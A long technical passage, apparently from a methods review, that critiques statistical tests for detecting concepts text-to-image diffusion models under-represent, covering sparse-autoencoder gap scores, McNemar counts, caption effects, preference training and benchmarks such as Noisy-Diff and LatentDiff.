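The proof also assumes that all 20,000 images are independent. But a generated image depends on its caption, which describes the real image in the same pair. If the caption is about garden birds, both images are more likely to have a feeder. We can reasonably treat the pairs as independent, though, and apply the inequality to $n$ pairs instead of $2n$ images. Replacing a pair can change δ by up to $2L/n$, so the exponent falls to $n\varepsilon^2/(2L^2)$, a quarter of the printed one.

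(Strictly, the inequality limits the distance from the average estimate, which isn't quite δ because the sigmoid is curved. Applying it to the difference in averages and then converting to δ avoids this and gives the same exponents.)

Searching all 32,000 features for gaps requires the errors to be small for all of them at once. Multiplying the probability of a large error in one feature by 32,000 gives a simple upper bound on the probability of a large error in any of them. With $M = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, δ stays within the following errors with 95% probability.

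| Version of the bound | One feature | All 32,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| With the exponent corrected | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| Also allowing for the pairing | 0.068 | 0.133 |

These limits are good enough for a feature near the threshold, because the sigmoid is flatter there. For a feature that scores exactly 0.1, the last version puts the true score between about 0.06 and 0.16, well below 0.5, even when it has to hold for all 32,000 features.

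The sample is large enough to show that the feeder's disappearance from 1% of images isn't due to chance, even though it moves δ by only 0.025. That change is smaller than every error in the table, so the theorem alone can't rule out chance. But the theorem assumes the worst case, in which strengths constantly jump between 0 and 10, whereas a rare feature is nearly always at 0. The real average of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.01, and a drop to zero is ten times that.

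### Counting images instead

A simpler measure is the number of images in which the feature is active. Bohacek and colleagues count this for real images to estimate how common each concept is. Sreelatha and colleagues search for rare attributes inside a generator by combining activation frequency with a measure of how distinctive the attribute's meaning is. Counting active images on both the real and generated sides of a pair gives a test that works for rare features.

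Pairs in which the feature is active in both images, or in neither, don't reveal any difference. Let $b$ be the number of pairs where it is active only in the real image, and $c$ the number where it is active only in the generated one. If the feature were equally common in both sets, each of these $b + c$ pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of $c$ or fewer going to the generated side is

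$$P = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{i}$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. For the vanished feeder, 100 real images have the feature and no generated image does, so $b = 100$, $c = 0$ and $P = 2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference, yet the same data gave δ = 0.475.

With 32,000 features, some will look suppressed by luck. If we want at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm, each feature has to reach

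$$P \le \frac{0.05}{32{,}000} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

The smallest significant split is 20 real images to 0 generated ones, which gives $P = 9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. A split of 19 to 0 gives $P = 1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ and just misses the threshold. (A search that also looks for exaggerated features needs 21 to 0.) Twenty images are 0.2% of 10,000, about a hundredth of the 22% that the printed δ requires.

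A feature whose true prevalence is exactly 0.2% has only about an even chance of appearing in at least 20 of the 10,000 real images. A feature with a prevalence of 0.01% would need about 200,000 pairs to reach the same 20-image minimum.

The test can also detect a partial shortage if the concept is common enough. The next table covers the hardest case, in which no pair has the feature in both images.

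| Real images with the feature | Most generated images that still count as a shortage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 13 |
| 100 | 43 |
| 500 | about 360 |

Pairing real and generated images makes the test more sensitive when both images in a pair often have the feature. Suppose 60 real images and 30 generated ones have the feature. If no pair has it in both, $P$ is about 0.001, which is not small enough for a search through 32,000 features. If 25 pairs have it in both, then $b = 35$ and $c = 5$, and $P$ falls to $7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is small enough. Comparing only the two totals loses this added sensitivity because the totals are the same in both cases.

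The limit for each feature could also be less strict. The usual approach is the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which allows a small share of the listed features, say 5%, to be false alarms. If 1,000 features are listed, the limit for each one rises to 0.0016, and a count of 10 against 0 is enough. That seems reasonable for a first list, since somebody has to check the candidates against images anyway.

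The count needs a rule for when a feature is active. The simplest rule is to count any strength above zero on any token, but this is risky because any of an image's 261 tokens could activate the feature by accident. Suppose feeders appear in 20 real images and no generated ones, and the feature also responds faintly to something else in 100 other images of each kind. The totals are 120 and 100, which makes the shortage hard to detect ($P$ is about 0.1 if no pair has the feature in both images). A higher cut-off would remove the faint responses. The researcher should choose it on other images, for example as the lowest strength at which most images show a feeder, because choosing it on the comparison set could easily create a false gap. Comparing the whole distribution of strengths, as Jensen–Shannon scores do, avoids the need for a cut-off.

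Common features have the opposite problem. A feature that is active in 5,000 real images and 4,500 generated ones passes easily, but a difference that small could come from the cleaner texture of generated images. So a report of a gap should include the size of the shortage alongside $P$. For example, the vanished feeder's feature is active in 1% of real images and, with 95% confidence, in less than 0.03% of generated ones (with no cases in $n$ images, the upper limit is about $3/n$). The report should also include the feature's mean strength in the images where it is active, because a generator might draw a concept often enough but too small or too faintly.

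The test treats each pair as separate evidence. Online shops often reuse the same product photograph, and 20 copies of one picture with nearly the same caption provide evidence about only one request. A researcher should therefore remove near-duplicates before counting.

### Captions that leave the concept out

Neither the count nor δ accounts for whether the prompt mentioned the concept. Web captions are often short, and many leave out most of what is in the picture. For example, a photograph of a robin on a feeder may be captioned "Robin in winter", which doesn't mention the feeder.

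In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 real images show a bird feeder, but only 50 captions mention one. The generator draws a feeder for 90% of those captions and never for the others.

| Captions | Pairs | Real images with a feeder | Generated images with a feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a feeder | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Don't mention a feeder | 9,950 | 450 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 45 |

The generator draws 91% fewer bird feeders in total than it should, and the count test would put them near the top of the list. But the generator can draw them, since a user who types "bird feeder" gets one nine times out of ten.

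The shortage among the other 9,950 captions is still real. "Robin in winter" doesn't rule out a feeder, and a generator that had learned perfectly which images go with which captions would sometimes include one. It couldn't identify the 450 captions whose photographs had feeders, but over all these captions it would draw feeders at the real rate of 4.5%. Imprecise captions alone would therefore not produce a gap in a perfect generator. The totals combine two possible faults, failing to draw a concept when the caption mentions it and rarely including it when the caption doesn't. The two DIMCIM scores of Teotia and colleagues separate these faults in the same way.

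Let $q$ be the share of the concept's real images whose captions name it, and $h$ how often the generator draws it when the caption does. Let $u$ be how often the generator draws it unasked, as a fraction of the real rate. If every image whose caption names the concept also shows it, then

$$\frac{\text{generated images with the concept}}{\text{real images with the concept}} = q\,h + (1 - q)\,u$$

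In the example, this is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.09$. When $q$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on $u$. A generator with $h = 0$ and $u = 1$, which includes feeders at the normal rate when no one asks for them but never when someone does, would get 0.9 and look almost fine. Teotia and colleagues found that a generator draws closed wings by default but struggles with them on request, which is a milder form of the same problem.

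Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Among the pairs whose real and generated images differed most, they found some with vague or noisy captions and others where the caption was clear and the generator still failed. In the ICLR version, they had a vision-language model review 200 such pairs, and about 56% were genuine failures with clear captions. Because these pairs were chosen for their large differences, we can't use the figure to estimate what share of the suppressed features are genuine. It does suggest that people should read the caption before attributing a large difference to the generator.

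The remedy is to report the counts separately for captions that name the concept and captions that don't, as in the table. A search for "bird feeder" finds most of the relevant captions, and a language model can look for less obvious ones, such as "feeding station" or a product name. If the shortage is confined to captions that don't mention feeders, it reflects what the generator draws by default. If a shortage also appears when captions name the concept, as it does for Kandinsky, the generator under-represents the concept even when asked for it.

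Often, too few captions name the concept. If a concept is at the 0.2% minimum and one in ten of its captions names it, only two pairs have a caption that does. But after identifying feeders through the search, the researcher can collect new captions that mention them and generate images from those captions. With only one feature to test, the limit of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ no longer applies, and a split of 5 to 0 is enough to give $P = 0.03$.

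Another option is to have a vision-language model write a full description of every real image and generate from those descriptions. The prompts would then include far more of the visible concepts. But long descriptions are unlike what most people type, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder cuts off anything beyond 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a feeder mentioned at the end might never reach the generator.

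Captions rarely mention some concepts, such as the shadow under a dog. For these, prompting with the original captions only shows what the generator does by default. Testing whether it can follow a request requires prompts that ask for the shadow.

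## A worked diagnosis of four diffusion models

Bohacek and colleagues ran the whole comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky 2.1. By their account, all four trained on LAION-5B or on collections derived from it, which makes a random sample of 10,000 LAION images a reasonable standard for what the generators should be able to draw. They also tested a fifth version, Stable Diffusion 1.5 after extra training on people's preferences. Everything together took about 202 GPU-hours. (Their breakdown adds up to 202 only if the SAE took 24 hours on each of three GPUs, or 72 GPU-hours, instead of the 24 they list.)

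| Generator | Guidance | Skewness of gap scores | Correlation with SD 1.5's gap scores | Suppressed concepts they name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | −0.40 | – | White areas of documents, glossy DVD discs |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | −0.54 | 0.82 | White areas of documents |
| PixArt | 7.5 | −0.40 | 0.41 | White areas of documents |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 4.0 | −0.23 | 0.46 | White areas of documents, pans, bird feeders |

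Like guidance, image size could explain some of the differences between the rows. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose checkpoint is meant for 768 pixels, ran at 512, as PixArt did. The lost detail probably matters little, because DINOv2 splits a picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each usually 14 pixels wide, so its input is only 224 pixels across. A bigger risk is poor composition, such as objects cut off at the edge, when a generator runs at a size it wasn't trained for. Of the four models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the most lopsided scores and PixArt has the widest spread. Kandinsky, which ran at the lowest guidance, has the least lopsided scores. Rerunning Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 768 pixels and Kandinsky at a guidance of 7.5 would show how much of these differences is due to the settings.

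### Larger losses than gains

All four skewness values are negative, and Bohacek and colleagues conclude that generators consistently tend to suppress concepts. Skewness measures which side of a distribution has the longer tail:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\text{average of } (\delta - \bar\delta)^3}{(\text{standard deviation of } \delta)^3}$$

Cubing keeps the sign and gives large differences far more weight than small ones. Suppose one feature falls by 5 and five others each rise by 1. The average change is zero and the skewness is about −1.8, even though five of the six features became stronger. A negative value therefore means that the largest falls are bigger than the largest rises, but it doesn't measure how many features fell.

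The design of the SAE makes something like this toy example likely. It keeps five features on each of an image's 261 tokens, so 10,000 images have about 13 million active entries whether they are real or generated. If a feature is active on fewer tokens, others must be active on more. A generator therefore can't make every concept active on fewer tokens, although it can make the active ones weaker. In the four generators' images, some features seem to be active much less often than in real images, and many others slightly more often.

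Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the skew. Comparing two random sets of real images should give a skewness near zero, because swapping the sets reverses every difference. But the four negative values aren't independent results, since each comparison uses the same real images. A texture difference shared by all four models' images could also lengthen the left tail in each comparison, if features learned from photographs respond less well to generated pictures.

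The comparison does not test unseen concepts, although Bohacek and colleagues present its result under the heading "Generative Image Models Cannot Produce Unseen Concepts". The real images come from the collection that, by their account, the generators learned from, so the question is why the generators fail to reproduce some of the concepts in it.

### How much the generators have in common

The gap scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions have a correlation of 0.82, so they share about two thirds of their variance. The correlation is 0.41 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt and 0.46 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kandinsky, so these pairs share about a sixth and a fifth of their variance. Bohacek and colleagues infer that some gaps are common to all the generators, probably because of the data, and that others are specific to one model.

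The lower correlations are weak evidence for common gaps. Write $r_k$ for feature $k$'s average in the real images, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ for its averages in the images from two generators. Before the sigmoid, the gaps are $a_k - r_k$ and $b_k - r_k$. If $r_k$ happens to be too high in this sample, both generators will appear to suppress the feature. Now suppose that both generators are perfect and the three averages differ only by independent sampling noise with variance $s^2$. Then

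$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_k - r_k,\ b_k - r_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_k - r_k)} = \frac{s^2}{2s^2} = 0.5$$

Two generators with no gaps would have a correlation of 0.5, higher than the 0.41 and 0.46 in the table. The shared captions don't change the 0.5 figure as long as they make all three averages equally similar to each other.

In the real data, noise probably accounts for only part of the correlation, because the correlation depends most on large gaps, which can be measured fairly well with 10,000 images. Scoring each generator on a different half of the pairs would easily remove the problem, because the two generators would then share no real images.

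The difference between 0.82 and the two lower figures is more reliable, because all three comparisons use the same real images. A list of gaps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good guide to the gaps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but a poor guide to those in Kandinsky.

Bohacek and colleagues also drew a map for each generator with UMAP, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. Each of the 32,000 features is a dot, coloured by its gap score. Suppressed features formed patches on the map, which the researchers take as a sign that the gaps have a structure. The patches may come partly from the dictionary, because features that are active on the same images end up close together and archetypal SAEs learn some near-duplicates. If a generator draws few documents, the features for white paper, printed text and page edges will all be suppressed, and one missing kind of picture will look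 like a whole region of missing concepts.

### White paper, pans and black shadows

Bohacek and colleagues ranked the features by gap score and inspected both ends of the list to find examples. Their public web tool lets anyone do the same. It shows a card for each feature with its statistics, its most typical real and generated images, and the features that often appear with it.

Among the suppressed concepts, all four generators failed to reproduce the solid white of a document. The caption in the published example explicitly mentions the white area, so a vague prompt isn't the reason. Kandinsky leaves out pans, which the other three generators draw accurately.

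The evidence is more convincing for pans, where one generator failed, than for white paper, where all four did. The other three generators drew pans from the same captions, which shows that the captions were adequate and that the pan feature works on generated images. Neither check is available for white paper. That feature may respond only to the perfectly even white of a scan or screenshot, and not to a generated page with a slight tint or texture. The generators would then be drawing blank paper that is not quite white, which is a real difference but a much smaller one than drawing no blank paper. This could be tested by painting the pale areas of the generated documents pure white and checking whether the feature activates.

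The exaggerated concepts include shadows under animals, wooden backgrounds and palm trees. The shadows are nearly solid black in the generated pictures but fainter and more varied in the photographs. The generated pictures differ from the photographs in how shadows look as much as in how often they appear, and the gap score can't separate the two.

Bohacek and colleagues looked for concepts that only one generator exaggerates and found no clear example, so they suggest that exaggeration is roughly universal across generators. They based this on looking through the top of the rankings by hand. If they are right, generators should disagree mostly about the suppressed features. Calculating the correlations separately for scores above and below 0.5 would test this.

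### Are rare concepts worse off?

For each feature, Bohacek and colleagues counted its activations in the real images and plotted the count against the size of the gap. Rarer features tended to have larger gaps, especially among suppressed features. They conclude that many gaps come from concepts that few images contain, and suggest giving images of these concepts more weight in training or adding more of them.

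The gap score as printed would tend to show the opposite, because a rare feature's average strength is already low and can't fall by much. Dividing all the differences by their overall spread wouldn't change this, because it enlarges them all by the same factor.

Rescaling each feature separately, for example by its own average, could produce the reported pattern, but rare features would then have larger gaps partly by chance. Even with a perfect generator, the count for a feature active in 400 images would typically vary by about 20 (5%) between samples, while the count for a feature active in four images would vary by about two (50%).

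Chance alone doesn't explain why the rare features mostly fell, though. In a second sample, they should rise slightly more often than they fall, because some of them looked rare in the first sample only by chance. The downward trend may therefore be real, but it could still come from the dictionary rather than the generators if rare features tend to be narrower, responding only to a particular view of an object in a particular kind of photograph.

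Pooling the features would give a clearer test. A researcher could use half of the real images to pick, say, 1,000 features that are each active in about ten images, then count their activations in the other half and in images generated from the same captions. With about 10,000 activations in the real images, a 10% shortage in the generated ones would be easy to see, regardless of which features were affected.

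### Why a close match can be a bad sign

So far, all the results concern averages over the whole set. Bohacek and colleagues also measured how far each generated image is from the real image with the same caption, using the distance between their lists of feature strengths:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \xi(x') - \xi(x) \rVert_2$$

The pairs furthest apart came from a mix of vague captions and genuine failures. Among the closest pairs, Bohacek and colleagues found what they describe as copies of templates from the training data, with the same clothing outlines and arrangements of objects recurring. This is plausible because the real images come from LAION, so a generator may have trained on the same picture it is being compared with. But similar DINOv2 features don't prove copying. Online shops show thousands of shirts in the same pose on the same white background, so any competent picture of such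 a shirt will be close to the original. A plain image also activates few distinct features, which leaves few for the generator to get wrong.

Generating several pictures from the same caption with different starting noise would help distinguish these explanations. If the generator has memorised an image, the same details should appear each time, including accidental ones such as a crease in the fabric.

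The distance has a more general problem, which affects anyone who uses it to rank generators. A caption leaves many details open, and a good generator should fill them in differently each time. Suppose that for some caption a feature has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ in real images, and mean $\mu'$ and variance $s'^2$ in generated ones. If the generator fills in the details independently of the particular photograph, the expected squared difference is

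$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z' - z)^2\big] = (\mu' - \mu)^2 + s^2 + s'^2$$

The last term penalizes variety. A perfect generator, with $\mu' = \mu$ and $s' = s$, gets $2s^2$, while one that produced exactly the average every time would get only $s^2$.

For example, suppose 20% of the photographs captioned "a garden bird" include a feeder, and the feeder feature has strength 1 when an image includes a feeder and 0 otherwise.

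| Generator | Share of its images with a feeder | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the original photograph | 20% | 0 |
| Never draws a feeder | 0% | 0.20 |
| Draws feeders at the right rate | 20% | 0.32 |

On average, images from the generator with a complete blind spot for feeders are closer to the photographs than images from the one that draws feeders correctly. This distance is useful for finding pairs to inspect, but it is a bad measure of under-representation.

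### What preference training changed

Bohacek and colleagues compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the outputs that people preferred when they chose between pairs. The two versions differ only in their denoising network, and the researchers ran both with the same captions and, as far as they report, the same settings. With DPO, the distances between generated and real images had a lower median and a narrower spread. They conclude that preference training brings the generator closer to the real distribution of concepts and reduces both suppression and exaggeration.

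They had started from earlier research arguing that this kind of training makes a model's outputs less diverse, and their result doesn't contradict it. A generator that loses variety while keeping the same average will move closer to the photographs, as the formula above shows. DPO may also have made the pictures follow the captions more closely, an improvement that would reduce the distance too. We can't tell from distances between single pairs which of these happened.

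It is also unclear what the published histogram measures. The main text describes the distance $d$, but the appendix says that the researchers applied a sigmoid to each feature's difference and took the mean. If a generator draws a dog instead of a cat, the cat feature might fall by 3 and the dog feature rise by 3. The distance $d$ is then about 4.2, but the two sigmoid values average 0.5, the same as for two identical images. On this scale, a lower median could mean that the pictures are further from the originals, unless the researchers removed the signs of the differences first.

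They generated 10,000 images with each version, so the data for a better comparison should exist. One could count how many of those images activate each feature and check whether the features that were too rare before DPO became more common. If many of them became even rarer while the distances shrank, DPO would have made the under-representation worse.

### Features that appear together

A generator can draw two things at the right rates but draw them together at the wrong rate. Suppose that in 100 photographs, birds and feeders appear in 20 each and together in 18. A generator might produce 20 pictures with birds and 20 with feeders but put them together in only four, the number expected by chance. Neither feature would have a gap, even though the generator has not reproduced the association between birds and feeders.

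Bohacek and colleagues looked for such errors in the co-occurrence matrix $Z^\top Z$, where each row of $Z$ holds one image's feature strengths. The entry for features $j$ and $k$ is the product of their strengths, added up over all the images:

$$(Z^\top Z)_{jk} = \sum_{\text{images } i} Z_{ij}\,Z_{ik}$$

With 32,000 features, the matrix covers about 512 million pairs. The number of pairs that appeared together was nearly the same for generated and real images at every threshold tested, but many of the pairs were different. The paper also compares the matrices' 100 leading eigenvectors, which are the strongest patterns of features rising and falling together. The generated patterns partly matched the real ones, with more mixing among the weaker patterns. The paper suggests that such errors may contribute to failures on scenes with several objects.

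Some of this would happen even with a perfect generator. If a pair of features appears together in one image in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of not containing it. More than a third of such pairs in the real set would be missing from the generated set by chance, and other pairs would take their place. The weaker eigenvectors can also differ by chance, because when two patterns are almost equally strong, a small change in the data can blend them into two different ones.

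The analysis lacks a baseline comparison between two separate sets of real images. If they differ from each other about as much as the generated images differ from the real ones, there is nothing to explain. Bohacek and colleagues note that 10,000 images may be too few to capture how rare concepts combine. For a diagnosis, it makes more sense to pick a few pairs of common features whose names have been checked and count how often each pair appears together.

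### Are newer generators any better?

All four generators date from 2022 or 2023, and image generation has changed a great deal since. No one seems to have published the same diagnosis for the generators of 2025 and 2026. The closest work, by Sreelatha and colleagues, covers generators only up to SDXL, and it looks for rare attributes that a generator still represents instead of comparing its output with real images. The evidence on newer generators therefore comes from studies that use other methods to answer narrower questions.

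In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1 to generate 200 images of each of 41 concepts, including striped patterns, leather, steeples and guitarists. To measure variety, they used CLIP to score how similar the images of each concept were to one another, with 1 meaning identical.

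| Images | Average similarity within a concept |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.743 |
| Flux | 0.858 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.911 |

All three generators produced less varied images than the real collections contain. This result didn't depend on CLIP. Astolfi and colleagues also calculated a direction for each concept inside several image classifiers, using two separate random groups of images of that concept. The two directions agreed more closely for generated images than for real ones, whatever the group size.

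The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Every object prompt used the same template, which asked for a realistic photo with natural lighting and "minimal background distractions", while real collections contain bad lighting and plenty of distractions. A fairer test would use the captions of the real images, as Bohacek and colleagues did. Every prompt also names the concept, so the study can show that a generator draws a concept with too little variety, but not that it draws it too rarely.

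Newer generators also have trouble with rare subjects. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, SearchGen-Bench, from the kinds of requests people make on a commercial image platform. They cover subjects such as game characters, the flag of Bhutan and the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. Of the 31,537 visual subjects collected, 93% appeared in only one prompt. Open generators, including versions of Flux.2 and Qwen-Image, scored between 21 and 28 out of 100. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) reports similarly low scores for standard generators on another benchmark of knowledge-heavy prompts.

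Wang and colleagues argue that these generators lack knowledge, not drawing skill. On the 651 prompts that call for outside knowledge, the larger Flux.2 model they tested scored 24.2 for including the right visual details and 16.9 for resembling reference images, but 48.6 for physical plausibility. The separation isn't as clean as they suggest, because they count rendering text as a drawing skill, and the same model scored only 7.2 on it. They also selected the 100 easier prompts in their comparison because generators did well on them, which exaggerates the drop on the others.

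A low score on this benchmark is a different kind of failure from Kandinsky's failure with bird feeders, because a mascot that appeared after a generator's training data was collected can't be under-represented relative to that data. Older subjects could be, but checking would require knowing how often each one occurs in the training images, which the developers of most newer generators don't publish.

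*ImagenWorld* (Sani et al., 2026) also provides some evidence on documents. People evaluated recent generators on a wide range of tasks and found them strong on artistic and photorealistic images but weak on screenshots and information graphics. Carefully chosen training data, as in Qwen-Image, narrowed the gap on text-heavy images. These findings make it more likely that documents are a real difficulty rather than a quirk of one SAE feature, although garbled text in a screenshot is a different fault from a missing blank area.

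Repeating the original diagnosis on a newer generator would take fairly little compute. The SAE is public, and Bohacek and colleagues needed only about 26 GPU-hours for each generator, 20 of them to produce the images. Larger models would take longer. Commercial systems are harder to diagnose because some of them do more than run an image model. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-Image-2's steady scores to live web search behind its interface. If such a system draws a bird feeder correctly, it may have searched for one first, in which case the comparison would measure the search engine as well as the generator.

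## Checking the diagnosis against planted gaps and new images

A list of suppressed features can miss real gaps and include concepts that the generator draws well. Researchers can test for missed gaps by creating a known difference between two sets of images and seeing whether the method detects it. They can check a listed concept by prompting the generator for new pictures of it.

### Planting a difference in photographs

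Noisy-Diff is a test that Flora and colleagues built from COCO photographs, with planted differences that may affect only a few images. One example starts with all the photographs of dogs. Those that also show a surfboard go into set A, those with a motorcycle go into set B, and any with both are left out. The remaining dog photographs are split between the two sets, so both contain many ordinary pictures of dogs. A good method should detect that B lacks surfboards and A lacks motorcycles.

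Flora and colleagues did this for six categories (dogs, cats, bicycles, motorcycles, backpacks and televisions) and many pairs of planted objects, which gave 1,826 comparisons. Photographs with the planted object made up about 5% to 50% of the category.

### Comparing distributions instead of averages

LatentDiff, their method for finding such differences, encodes each image with CLIP and passes the result through an SAE from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the strengths in each set. If $\pi_A(i)$ is the share of set A's images in bin $i$, and $\pi_B(i)$ the share of set B's, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the histograms is

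$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \pi_A(i)\ln\frac{\pi_A(i)}{\eta(i)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \pi_B(i)\ln\frac{\pi_B(i)}{\eta(i)}, \qquad \eta(i) = \frac{\pi_A(i) + \pi_B(i)}{2}$$

It is 0 for identical histograms and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for histograms that don't overlap. It is never negative, so LatentDiff uses the difference in averages to tell which set has more of the feature.

The divergence ranks rare features more sensibly than δ does. With one bin for "inactive" and one for "active", the feeder feature that vanishes from 1% of images scores 0.0035, and the common feature that falls from 30% of images to 25% scores 0.0016. δ, the difference in averages, ranked them in the opposite order. When a concept vanishes from a small share $p$ of the images, its divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p\ln 2$, however strong the feature was.

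But with more bins, the divergence also rises when a feature's strength differs between the two sets. Suppose a feature is active in half the images of each set, but always more strongly in the real ones, so that the active parts of the two histograms don't overlap. Its divergence is 0.35, about 100 times the feeder's, even though the feature is just as common in the generated images.

The choice of bins can also go wrong for rare features. Flora and colleagues used the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which sets the bin width to

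$$\frac{2 \times \text{interquartile range}}{\sqrt[3]{n}}$$

for $n$ images. If a feature is inactive in more than three quarters of the images, its interquartile range is zero, and so is the width. Flora and colleagues don't say what they did in such cases. Some software falls back on a single bin, which would give every rare feature a divergence of zero.

LatentDiff also drops some features before ranking the rest: the half whose images have least in common, and the 10% that are most active across both sets. Dropping the most active features keeps "dog" out of a comparison between two sets of dog photographs, but it could hide a generator's shortage of something very common, such as plain white backgrounds. LatentDiff names the remaining features using a list of 20,000 common English words.

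### Finding differences that have no feature

The dictionary may have no feature for surfboards, so LatentDiff has a second branch that doesn't use the SAE. It trains a small classifier to tell which set an image came from, given its CLIP vector $h$. With sets of equal size, the classifier's output before the sigmoid approximates the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\log r(h) = \log \frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)}$$

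Here $p_A(h)$ and $p_B(h)$ measure how common images like this one are in each set. The ratio is useful even when the classifier is nearly always guessing. Suppose 5% of set A shows surfboards, 5% of set B shows motorcycles, and the other 95% of each set is ordinary dogs. Even a perfect classifier can only guess on the ordinary dogs, so it's right just 52.5% of the time. But the surfboard photographs have a very high ratio and the ordinary dogs a ratio near 1, so sorting by the ratio puts the surfboards at the top.

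LatentDiff takes the ten most distinctive images from each set. A captioning model describes them, and GPT-5-mini summarises how the two groups of captions differ. This branch can find anything CLIP represents, whether or not the SAE has a feature for it.

### How much LatentDiff recovered

Flora and colleagues compared LatentDiff with VisDiff, an earlier method that captions a random sample of images and has a language model propose the differences. They used a separate model to turn each answer and the planted label (such as "surfboard") into vectors, then scored the answer by the cosine similarity between the two. For LatentDiff, they took the best match among five candidates. VisDiff took 5.4 hours, compared with about one hour for the SAE branch, so they limited the comparison to 15 pairs of sets per category.

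| Method | Average similarity to the planted label |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 |
| LatentDiff, five SAE features | 0.548 |
| LatentDiff, five descriptions from the classifier branch | 0.615 |
| LatentDiff, three SAE features and two descriptions | 0.678 |

The mix of three and two was the best of the six tried on these same pairs, so its score is slightly inflated, but the other mixes also scored at least 0.64. The classifier branch did better than the SAE branch when each supplied all five candidates. So on this test, the SAE was useful mainly as one of two sources of candidates.

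Dictionary size made little difference. SAEs with dictionaries from 2 to 64 times as long as the CLIP vector all scored between 0.51 and 0.55. But COCO's labelled objects are common things like surfboards, so this comparison doesn't test whether a larger dictionary would help with rare concepts. Allowing more active features raised the score more, from 0.526 with five to 0.613 with 30.

These scores measure similarity between words, so a score of 0.548 doesn't mean that LatentDiff found 55% of the planted gaps. In one comparison, where horses were the planted difference, LatentDiff answered "pasture" and scored 0.58, which is above the SAE branch's average. "Pasture" is a reasonable clue to horses, but anyone who took it literally would report the wrong missing concept. Flora and colleagues also don't report what five randomly chosen features would score, so it's hard to tell how far 0.548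 is above chance.

LatentDiff's first answer exactly matched the planted label 7.8% of the time, and one of its first five answers did so 23.9% of the time. (These percentages fit 14 and 43 out of 180 planted objects.) For GSCLIP, an earlier method that also works with CLIP's vectors, the figures were 2.8% and 12.2%. Exact matching is too strict, because it counts a surfboard feature named "surfing" as a failure. On another dataset, where the methods could choose from only 66 labels, LatentDiff's first answer was right 46% of the time. Two of the 66 labels counted as correct, so guessing would have been right about 3% of the time.

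A better measure would leave out the names. COCO's labels show which photographs contain surfboards, so a researcher could find the feature that best matches those photographs and check how high LatentDiff ranks it. This would measure how often LatentDiff detects a gap, and would separate failures to find a gap from failures to name it.

### Rarer differences and larger sets

The SAE branch did about equally well on rare and common differences. The correlation between its score and the planted object's scarcity was −0.014, compared with −0.230 for VisDiff, where a negative value means worse results on rarer objects. With so few pairs, the gap between the methods could be chance. But across all 1,826 comparisons, the SAE branch's correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.13 in every category, so its scores seem to drop little as the object becomes rarer, from 50% to 5%.

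To test rarer differences, Flora and colleagues split the ImageNet training set into two halves of about 650,000 images and removed a different group of classes from each. Each group had between 6,500 and 30,000 images, so the rarest differences affected about 1% of a set. The average similarity fell to 0.41. It's hard to say how much of that drop came from rarity, because the labels were also vaguer. For example, LatentDiff produced "armor" for the label "protective cover" and "builder" for "building". The score stayed about the same as the sets grew from 200,000 to a million images. Encoding the images took about ten hours on one H100, and each comparison then took minutes.

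A generator's gaps may be even smaller than 1%. A concept that appears in 20 of 10,000 photographs, the minimum for the count test, has a prevalence of 0.2%, and nobody has planted differences that small in this benchmark.

Noisy-Diff doesn't measure false alarms either, because every pair of sets has a planted difference. Comparing two sets with nothing planted would show how many gaps the method reports when there are none.

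### Planting gaps in a generator's output

Noisy-Diff's biggest limitation for diagnosis is that both of its sets are real photographs. A diagnosis compares real photographs with generated images, and the two sets may differ overall in texture and composition as well as in the missing concept. LatentDiff's classifier would probably learn to tell photographs from generated images, as Willi and colleagues' classifier did. The ten photographs it ranks as most distinctive might then be the most cluttered or grainy ones instead of the ones with bird feeders. The SAE branch has a similar problem, because differences in texture can shift the strengths of common features and give them a large divergence.

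An edited generator, such as the copy of Stable Diffusion that Shi and colleagues studied, which had bicycles removed, would make a more realistic test. A researcher could generate images from the same captions with the original and the edited copy, compare each set with the real photographs, and check whether bicycles rank higher among the edited copy's gaps. Editing can damage other concepts too, so the researcher would also need to check which concepts the copy can no longer generate.

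A simpler option is to plant the gap in the generated images. The researcher picks a concept that the generator draws well, such as bicycles, and replaces some of the generated images that contain a bicycle with images made from the same captions with the bicycle removed. Repeating the test with concepts that appear in 5%, 1% and 0.2% of the images would show how rare a concept can be before the method misses the gap.

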